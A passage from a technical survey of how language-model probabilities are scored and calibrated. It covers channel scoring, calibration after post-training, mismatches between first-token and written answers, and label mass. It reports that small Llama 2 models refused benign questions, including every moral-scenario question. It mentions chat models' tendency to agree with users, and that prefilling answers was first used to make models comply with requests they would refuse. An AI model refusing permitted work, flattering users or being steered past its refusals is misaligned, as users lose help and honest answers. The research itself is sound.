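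Neither score accounts for how common the classes are. Most studies of channel scoring treat all labels as equally likely, so they omit the factor P(y) from Bayes' rule.

### Why separate prompts give different answers

The derivation requires all four probabilities to come from one joint distribution over texts and labels, but a language model computes them from separate prompts. A left-to-right model computes P(y | x) by predicting "It was great" after a review, and P(x | y) by predicting the review after "It was great". These are different documents, and people may write them with different frequencies, so even a perfect model of text could give probabilities that violate the identity. Real models also make errors, which may differ between the two directions.

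In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' probabilities diverge from Bayes' rule. They used statements such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and evidence such as "I prefer reading social observers". They first compared the probability of the evidence after each of two authors' names, which gives the change in log-odds that Bayes' rule requires. They then put the evidence before the statement and measured how much the log-odds between the names actually changed.

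If the identity held, the two numbers would be equal in every case. Across the ten base models in their main results table, with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation between them ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. The actual change went in the required direction 64% to 76% of the time. It was also too small, since the line relating actual to required changes had a slope between 0.30 and 0.48 instead of 1. Larger models were generally more consistent. The researchers don't know why the changes were too small in all the models. Channel scoring and the PMI score can therefore choose different labels in practice, and experiments are needed to find out which is more accurate.

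### Noisy-channel prompting

*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on 11 datasets with GPT-2 Large. The term "noisy channel" comes from communication theory, where a receiver has to work out the original message from a distorted signal. Here the label is the message and the text is the signal. For film reviews, the labels are sentences such as "It was great" and "It was terrible", which come after the review in direct scoring and before it in channel scoring.

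The researchers used four wordings of the labels and, for the few-shot tests, five random sets of 16 labelled examples. They either put all the examples in one prompt or used 16 prompts with one example each and multiplied the probabilities. The table shows average accuracy over the datasets, with the average of each dataset's worst result in brackets.

| Prompt | Direct | PMI score | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
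| No examples | 43.5% (34.9%) | 50.5% (43.6%) | 52.0% (47.0%) |
| All examples in one prompt | 38.5% (29.1%) | 48.8% (36.9%) | 58.9% (50.8%) |
| One example per prompt | 41.4% (31.4%) | 55.8% (43.6%) | 57.3% (49.8%) |

Channel scoring had the best average in every row, and its lead was larger in the worst cases. Adding examples lowered the average accuracy of direct scoring but improved channel scoring. One likely reason is that majority label bias has less effect when the model predicts every word of the text instead of a label.

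The results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. Without examples, channel scoring got 48.7% right on Yahoo's question topics, compared with 35.3% for the PMI score. On electronics reviews, the PMI score led by 77.9% to 65.8%. Apart from an adjustment for label length, these gaps would be zero if the model's probabilities came from one coherent joint distribution.

Min and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which learns a few vectors to put in the prompt while the model stays fixed. With 16 examples, prompt tuning averaged 61.7% with channel scoring and 48.4% with direct scoring. When they left one class out of the training examples, direct methods could never predict that class, so they scored about 50% on two-class film reviews. Channel prompt tuning scored 85.5% because it takes the label as input, so it can use a new label without having learned to produce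 it.

Channel scoring isn't always better. Adjusting the output matrix, which converts hidden vectors into logits, gave 54.1% on TREC and 86.3% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, compared with 37.1% and 75.5% for channel prompt tuning. Min and colleagues suggest that these tasks are too different from ordinary text prediction. Direct methods also overtook channel prompt tuning when trained on the full training sets.

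### Gen-Z: describing the label in several ways

A bare label such as "negative" leaves out much of what shapes a text, including where it appeared and what it is about. Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *GEN-Z*, put this information in the label's description, for example "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race". They wrote one description per label, had ChatGPT produce 20 paraphrases and checked them by hand. The score of a label is the sum of the text's probabilities after up to ten of these paraphrases:

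score(y) = P(x | description 1) + P(x | description 2) + …

The method needs no labelled examples. The table gives macro-F1 scores for GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. The first three columns use one description without context.

| Task | Direct | PMI score | Channel | Channel with context | Gen-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.5 | 74.5 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 91.7 |
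| AG's News (topics) | 34.8 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 77.0 |
| DBPedia (14 classes) | 42.5 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.1 |
| HS18 (hate speech) | 17.4 | 37.2 | 50.2 | 55.8 | 62.6 |
| Emotions | 24.9 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 32.7 |

On SST-2, adding context to the description raised the score by 7.1 points, and using several paraphrases raised it by another 4.6. On the emotions dataset, the PMI score with several paraphrases reached 37.8, which was higher than Gen-Z's result. Paraphrases did not consistently improve direct scoring.

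Kumar and colleagues also compared Gen-Z with few-shot prompts containing 8 or 16 labelled examples. With domain-context calibration, the few-shot prompts did better than Gen-Z on SST-2 (94.0), AG's News (81.5) and DBPedia (92.4), but worse on HS18 (57.3). Many of Gen-Z's errors on DBPedia came from confusing albums, films and written works, whose short descriptions overlap. Gen-Z's results varied less between runs, so its main advantage may be stability when no labelled examples are available.

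The researchers left out models trained to follow instructions. These models mainly learn to produce an answer from a text, while channel scoring requires producing the text from an answer. The results may therefore not apply to the post-trained models that most people use.

### The cost of scoring the whole text

Channel scoring requires a separate run over the text for each label, so DBPedia's 14 classes take 14 runs, or 140 with ten paraphrases per class. Kasa and colleagues note that running the labels in parallel saves time but not computation. The method also requires the probabilities of the input text, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only generated words.

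Scoring a long text also tends to produce extreme probabilities. If each of a review's 200 tokens is 10% more probable under one label than under the other, the odds between the labels are about 190 million to one (1.1 to the power of 200). A small error repeated across many tokens compounds in the same way, so a channel score can rank the labels correctly while giving a badly overconfident restricted distribution.

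Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary classifiers, which predict the label from the text, with models that predict the text from its label. They trained all the models from scratch on nine datasets, using between 128 examples and the full training set. With 12-layer networks, the models that predict the text did better when there were few examples, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. With one-layer networks, only the ordinary classifier kept improving with more data. Putting the label after the text generally gave worse results than putting it first when data was scarce, and better results when data was plentiful.

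The label-first models were also more sensitive to missing words. With 12 layers, the label-first model's F1 score fell by 10% when 38% of a text's tokens were randomly deleted, while the ordinary classifier's fell by that much when 51% were deleted. On film reviews with five grades, the ordinary classifier's probabilities were well calibrated at every training size. The researchers used no pretrained models, so these results don't establish whether direct or channel scoring works better with a large language model.

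## Calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training

Early tests of whether language models' answer probabilities match their accuracy gave conflicting results. Jiang, Araki and colleagues found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated when answering questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The two teams used different models and computed confidence in different ways.

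### Full answers and option letters

Jiang and colleagues listed the options in the prompt, scored the full text of each answer and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. On one group of datasets, T5, a Google model that had learned to fill gaps in web text, got 31.3% of the questions right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.231. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question answering, got 76.9% right with an ECE of 0.095. On a harder set of questions, UnifiedQA got 43.7% right with an ECE of 0.222. After "Oxygen and sugar are the products of", it gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and gave the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00.

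Some of the error came from wording. In one question about a character who had practised for months before a driving test, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while its synonym "dedicated" had 0.94. Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each answer improved calibration slightly.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this competition between wordings by comparing only the probabilities of the option letters. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on MMLU, the combined multiple-choice tasks in the BIG Bench collection, and even TruthfulQA, which has questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

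The same models were less well calibrated when they had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter, so the scoring method probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Model size and training also matter. Jiang and colleagues found an ECE of 0.067 for the version of UnifiedQA with 11 billion parameters and 0.095 for the version with 3 billion. UnifiedQA had also been trained further, so it was no longer a base model.

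### "None of the above" and P(True)

Probabilities restricted to the listed options sum to one even if every option is wrong. To test whether their models could reject a whole list, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. Good calibration among listed options therefore doesn't show that a model can judge each answer on its own.

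The researchers tested this ability more directly with a prompt that contains a question and one proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "True". For each question, they tested the correct answer and one random wrong answer. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

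The models were worse at judging their own answers. The researchers had the models answer questions on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks, and then computed P(True) for those answers. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and on tasks with short answers it improved further when the prompt also showed five answers that the model had given to the same question. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, probably because a model's own mistakes tend to be answers to which it assigns a high probability.

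### Repairing calibration with a temperature

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had post-trained with rewards based on human preferences. Its probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. On a question with two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.993 to 0.88. Since one temperature worked for all three, post-training seems mainly to have made this model's distributions too sharp. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

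A temperature never changes which option has the highest probability. With two options, it also keeps the questions in the same order from least to most confident. Researchers measure how well this order separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. If a model is equally confident in every answer, a temperature can bring its ECE to zero, but its confidence still won't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

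The best temperature also varies between datasets. Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.35 on seven datasets, but the best value for their test datasets was 1.13. The higher value made the model underconfident in its most confident answers. Temperature scaling can still help on unfamiliar questions. On Jiang and colleagues' harder set, it lowered the ECE of an improved version of UnifiedQA from 0.144 to 0.075, while accuracy stayed at 43.1%.

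### Six models before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 drew attention to the problem by plotting the model's calibration before and after post-training. Developers have since largely stopped publishing such results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

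Outside researchers can make the comparison when a developer releases both versions of a model. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for six pairs of models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. Post-trained models normally work in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies. The researchers tested each post-trained model both with these markers and with the base model's plain prompt, to distinguish the effect of the format from that of the training. The table gives accuracy, then ECE.

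| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 0.066 | 68.8%, 0.118 | 69.1%, 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 0.057 | 78.6%, 0.080 | 79.3%, 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 0.043 | 69.8%, 0.240 | 73.0%, 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 0.040 | 82.1%, 0.113 | 83.2%, 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 0.062 | 57.0%, 0.384 | 58.1%, 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 0.103 | 74.4%, 0.223 | 74.5%, 0.245 |
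| Average | 68.1%, 0.062 | 71.8%, 0.193 | 72.9%, 0.220 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The average ECE rose by 15.8 percentage points, of which 13.1 came from post-training and 2.7 from the chat format. The Brier score also got worse for all six models, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the poorer probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE counts all four options as separate predictions, but the figures in the table fit a calculation that uses only the top answer. A model that gets 58% of the questions right and always gives its answer a probability of 1 would have an ECE of about 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over the top answers alone. Gemma 3 4B got 58.1% right in the chat format and had an ECE of 0.421. If the figures do cover only top answers, the model gave nearly all its answers a probability close to 1, whether right or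 wrong.

In all three families, the ECE rose less for the larger model. But a model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so overconfidence can raise the ECE less in a more accurate model. Gemma 3 27B was wrong 25.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.245, which suggests that it was almost as uniformly certain as the smaller Gemma. The Llama models remained less certain. The 8B version was wrong 30.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.167.

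The researchers didn't fit a temperature, so the table doesn't show how much of the damage a simple rescaling could undo.

Post-training also harms calibration beyond option letters. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that, on 22,267 factual queries, post-training raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.018 to 0.262 and that of Mistral-Nemo 12B from 0.017 to 0.264. The base models in the study usually assigned low probabilities to their wrong answers and made confident errors on at most 0.5% of the queries. After post-training, many invented answers had a probability of 0.95 or more.

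### Asking about each option in turn

A model's letter probabilities might be poorly calibrated even if it could judge an answer when asked directly, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately. They computed P(True) and had the models state their confidence as a percentage or in words from "very low" to "very high". Averaged over the six pairs, the ECE for P(True) was 0.096 for the base models and 0.288 for the post-trained models in the chat format. It rose from 0.393 to 0.608 for stated percentages and from 0.340 to 0.501 for confidence in words.

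In this test, a constant answer of 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. The base version of Gemma 3 4B came close to giving that constant answer. Its P(True) had an ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188, so it was well calibrated but gave almost no information about which options were correct. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE, 0.027, but a much better Brier score, 0.099, so its P(True) did separate right options from wrong ones.

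After post-training, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.655 for P(True) in the chat format. An ECE this large is possible only if the model gives wrong options an average probability above one half.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the chat format to test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They put the same answer either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The post-trained models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own, by an average of 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for confidence expressed in words. Calibration was also worse for these answers, with an ECE for P(True) 9.8 points higher on average.

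The researchers call this "ownership bias", although the models hadn't chosen most of these answers, because the researchers inserted all four options in turn. The effect therefore comes from the answer's place in the conversation. Some of it may also come from the wording, because the prompts for stated percentages asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a coherent judge's confidences would add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's reply, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't make the confidences coherent.

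The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, assigning a P(True) 7.6 points higher to answers presented as its own. The known tendency of chat models to agree with their users would have the opposite effect, making them more confident in the user's answer.

### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

Cross-entropy training fits a model to the next token and doesn't check whether the model's answers are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why base models' answers are often calibrated anyway. They study semantic calibration, which concerns an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. To measure it, they sample 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and group those that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's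 Paris". The share of replies in the largest group is the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, this confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

Suppose that a model has a confidence of 70% on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. We could correct this by multiplying the probability of every wording of its leading answer by 6/7, and that of every other reply by 4/3. The leading answer would then have a probability of 0.6 and all other replies together 0.4. When the leading answer is right, the loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

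0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

so the adjustment lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of the leading answer's probability, based only on the model's confidence, can lower its loss.

The next step is to assume that if such an adjustment is easy for the network to learn, pre-training should already have made it, because pre-training lowers the same loss. In earlier work, Nakkiran and others proved a related result for networks that reach the lowest loss possible for their size, but nobody has proved it for language models as developers train them.

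A model writes one token at a time, so to make the answer "Paris" less likely, it has to lower the probability of every opening that tends to lead there, including "It's". This requires estimating, at each point in the reply, how likely the reply is to end up meaning "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the network could make the adjustment if it had these estimates, but they don't prove that training would produce such a circuit.

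This only requires the model to predict which answers it is likely to give, not which one is right. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained a 52-billion-parameter model on a similar task, predicting from a question alone how often its own answers would be right. Its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often poor on other kinds of task.

The theory predicts that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't apply to models trained on rewards, because they no longer minimise cross-entropy. It also doesn't apply after chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

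Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference to calibration, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' tests with option letters. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

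Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This suggests that the training on preferences harmed calibration. The result fits the theory, since training on example answers still uses cross-entropy, but it comes from only one family of models.

With chain-of-thought, base models were underconfident on the mathematics problems. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the confidence is 60%, although the most common answer is right. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but the confidence was well below 100%.

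The researchers also directly tested the link between calibration and self-prediction. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. When an add-on learned to do this well, the underlying model tended to be well calibrated. This supports the mechanism, but the result is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that self-prediction caused the good calibration.

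The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer incorrectly. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration there, but their models could see the answer options.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

When a company doesn't provide log-probabilities, users can still ask the model how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people.

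To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The model also stated the probability that its guess was within a certain number of years, and the researchers compared this with the true probability calculated from US life tables. As the margin widened from one year to 20, average stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose more, from 9.6% to 92.0%. Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on this task than the others, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. They also rounded less often, with multiples of 5% making up 61% of their stated confidences, compared with 91% for the other models.

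Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, with stated confidence often slightly better. But the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Once the text contains "the answer should be: C", the model is almost certain to answer C, however doubtful the reasoning was, so the token probability mostly measures whether the model repeats its own conclusion.

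A model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens predicted correctness slightly better than the rating did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Yet six measures based on log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings. The ratings depended more on the network's activations just after the answer. When the researchers copied these activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the high rating fell.

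Earlier studies disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better measure. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result can depend on the prompt used to read the token probabilities. They had five post-trained models answer questions from four datasets and state a confidence with each answer. They then kept the answers and stated confidences fixed and computed the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities under two prompts. The original prompt asked for a short guess and a probability, and the other contained only the question and "Answer:".

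| Average over 20 combinations | Token score, question only | Token score, original prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |

When the prompt contained only the question, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token score did, but the token score did better with the original prompt. AUROC changed, which rescaling the scores could not have caused, so the prompt must have changed how the scores ranked the answers.

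The average ECE hardly changed, but the average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so the models went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Most of the increase came from the instruction to give a short guess. Without it, a chat model may put most of its probability on starting a full sentence, which would leave little for a bare answer.

Kim and Kang found much smaller effects when the models saw lettered options and answered with a letter. The AUROC gap between the two measures changed by only 0.043 on average, and their ranking never changed. Calibration error was stable for four of the five models but still varied greatly with the prompt for Qwen3.5-9B. A confidence threshold or temperature fitted with one prompt may therefore fail with another, even if the model and its answers stay the same.

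## When the first-token probability and the written answer disagree

A post-trained model often begins its reply to a multiple-choice question with a word like "Sure" or "I" instead of an option letter. A researcher can still rescale the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at that position so that they sum to one, but the result describes a reply that the model was unlikely to give.

Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.08, "C" 0.012, "A" 0.006, and "B" and "D" 0.001 each. The label mass is 0.02, and the restricted distribution puts 0.60 on "C". The 0.60 applies only to the one reply in 50 that starts with an answer letter. A reply that starts with "Sure" may go on to choose A, and one that starts with "I" may continue "don't have personal opinions".

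Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) call this misalignment in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They also describe misinterpretation, in which the first token matches an option's letter but isn't the model's answer, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". The probability of "A" then counts towards the first option, and checking the total probability on the option labels doesn't reveal the error.

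### How often the two disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token choices with written answers for six post-trained models: three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. They used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues from OpinionQA, and averaged the results over ten different orders of the options. The first-token choice was the option letter with the highest probability, including the letter for "Refused", which the survey questions offered as an option.

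Extracting the written answers was harder. A search for an option letter followed by a full stop classified only 55% of the survey replies correctly, so the researchers labelled 2,070 replies by hand and fine-tuned a Mistral model on most of them. The fine-tuned model classified 99% of the remaining replies correctly.

These are the results for MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter:

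| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods can have similar accuracy and still give different answers. For Mistral 7B v0.1, accuracy differed by less than one point, but the answers differed on 15% of the questions. The accuracies were close because each method got about the same number of questions right that the other got wrong. The disagreement has little effect on a benchmark score, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know how a model answers a particular question.

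On the survey questions, the mismatch rate ranged from 66.2% for the smallest Llama to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals were a major cause, though many mismatches did not involve them. The smallest Llama refused up to 51.4% of the time, either by choosing "Refused" or by declining to answer in its own words. When a model declines in its own words, the letter for "Refused" may still have a low probability.

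The smallest Llama also refused to give a written answer to any of the 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, but first-token scoring still produces an accuracy figure for this subject.

Stricter instructions helped only partly. Telling the models to start with a single letter, rather than just to select an option, lowered the mismatch on survey questions for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2. Showing a sample question with the answer "C" led to a higher mismatch than the instruction to start with a letter for five of the six models. The largest Llama's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time after this example, compared with 32% after the instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

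### Typos, reordered options and the Mistral exception

A written answer could be just as unstable as a first-token choice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested this on MMLU by adding typos, swapping letters or words, and reordering the options. They measured the entropy of each model's answers to different versions of the same question. Entropy is 0 if the answers are all the same and 1 if they split evenly between two options. The table gives the entropy for the first token, then for the written answer.

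| Model | Mismatch | Typos | Reordered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.87, 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63, 0.40 | 1.04, 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53, 0.33 | 0.96, 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.52, 0.52 |

Written answers were more stable than first-token choices for every model except Mistral. Mistral usually began its answer with the option letter, so both methods mostly recorded the same choice. For Gemma and the smaller Llama, written answers also showed less bias toward particular option letters than first-token choices corrected for that bias with PriDe.

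Part of the problem was that the answer often wasn't the first token. Llama 2 always began with a space, and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma made the first-token method slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

Written answers can also be stable because the model refuses to answer. On the moral scenarios, the smaller Llama model refused every question, so its written answers had a letter bias of zero. Some of the apparent advantage of written answers for the Llama models may therefore come from consistent refusals rather than consistent opinions or knowledge.

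### Forcing a different opening

In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) tested whether a model that gives one opening nearly all the probability answers worse when it starts with a different one. They used grade-school mathematics problems, where typical openings were words like "First", "Let" and "To". For each problem, they found the model's 20 most probable first tokens. They then forced the reply to begin with each one in turn and let the model write the rest as usual.

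| Post-trained model | Probability, top opening | Probability, 20th opening | Correct, top opening | Correct, 20th opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.653 | 1 in 78,000 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.773 | 1 in 18 million | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.974 | 1 in 265,000 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.995 | 1 in 3.1 million | 96.66% | 96.63% |

For the post-trained Gemma 4, the log-odds between the first and twentieth openings are about 15, yet correctness differs by only 0.03 points. The base model spread its probability more widely, and its correctness fell from 70.01% with the top opening to 55.30% with the twentieth. Its ranking of openings therefore predicted answer quality better than the post-trained model's much sharper ranking did.

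Training on rewards may explain some of this sharpening. The method that Kim and No studied gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, including the opening word. A common opening appears in more successful attempts, so training raises its probability more often, even if another opening would have worked just as well. Kim and No saw the top opening's probability rise during such training. But we can't tell from comparing the two Gemma versions which stage of post-training caused the sharpening.

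The experiment is limited evidence about multiple-choice answers, because "First" and "Let" leave the solution open, while "B" commits the model to an answer. The results are also flat partly because the post-trained model can recover from an unusual opening, which the base model may not be able to do. So the experiment shows that a sharp distribution over openings can be mostly a matter of style, but not that answer probabilities are uninformative.

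Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found similar sharpening in answers themselves by asking models for a random integer from 1 to 30, a request with no correct answer. The base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of about 0.03, close to an even share, while the post-trained version gave it 0.9996. In all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison, the post-trained version was further from an even distribution, though different models favoured different numbers. A model can therefore give an answer a probability near 1 when no fact favours that answer.

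### What the label mass can reveal

The simplest precaution is to report the label mass, which shows whether the model was about to give one of the listed answers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested label mass as a warning sign in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. In the prompt, they quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked the model how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note about the passage would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options.

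Many models answered the quoted question first. In one test of Qwen3 4B, the most probable first token was a letter in 118 of 120 cases, and the median label mass, the total probability on the five numbers, was about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling those probabilities to sum to one still produced a forecast for every passage. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUROC of 0.493 for predicting whether a reader model would answer correctly, which is no better than chance. The low label mass was enough to detect the problem without knowing the right answers.

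Rescaled scores can still be useful when the label mass is low. Guo and colleagues also examined P(True) as computed by lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating models' uncertainty. The library reads the log-probability of "True" at a position where Qwen3 usually writes an option letter. On MMLU, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The library's score had an AUROC of 0.503 on MMLU and 0.473 on a set of trivia questions. Rescaling "True" against "False" raised the AUROC to 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on the trivia questions.

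The reason is that

log P(True) = log(label mass) + log(share of "True" between the two labels)

The first term varies between questions for reasons that have little to do with correctness, and it can hide the information in the second term. Rescaling removes the first term, but it did not fix the reader forecasts. A low label mass is therefore a reason to check the scores against known outcomes, but it doesn't predict the result of that check.

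A high label mass can also mislead. In another test, putting a space in front of each of five rating options raised their combined first-token probability on Qwen3 4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five options then began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical.

Services that return only the 20 most probable tokens make the label mass harder to measure, because some option letters may be missing. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes assigning equal probabilities to all options if no usable option appears in the list. This makes a model that was about to refuse look the same as one evenly divided between the options.

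### Supplying the start of the answer

A researcher can also write the first words of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is:", and read the probabilities of the next token. This shows which option the model would choose if it had to answer immediately.

Cappelletti and colleagues tested this with eight post-trained models on 14 multiple-choice datasets. The added words raised average accuracy for every model, by between 1.8 points (Ministral 8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma 2 9B). For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid letter for 9.5% of questions without the added words and 99.3% with them. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. Calibration also improved on the four datasets for which they report it, though often only slightly. On MMLU, a variant of expected calibration error fell from 0.206 to 0.129 for Llama and from 0.187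 to 0.167 for Phi-4.

On three datasets, the method's accuracy was similar to or better than that of classified written replies. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the two methods chose the same options, since Mistral 7B v0.1 had nearly equal accuracies despite a 15% mismatch.

Supplying the start of a model's answer can also hide refusals. People first used the technique to make models comply with requests they would normally refuse, so on a sensitive survey question it may produce an opinion the model would never have given to a user.

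In Guo and colleagues' forecasting task, starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median label mass above one half for all nine models they tested. The average AUROC of the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.493 to 0.615. The Brier score improved from 0.475 to 0.254, still slightly worse than the 0.250 that always forecasting 50% would have scored. The added words got the model to answer the right question, but its forecasts were still inaccurate.

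The method can also fail outright. When Ansari started Mistral 7B's reply with "Answer: ", the total probability of answers containing only an integer was below 0.0001 for every range of numbers.

### Scoring whole answers

Researchers can score the full text of each option instead of its letter, as *JET* (2026) describes. But this score is the probability that the reply begins with that text, which can differ from the probability that the text is the whole reply.

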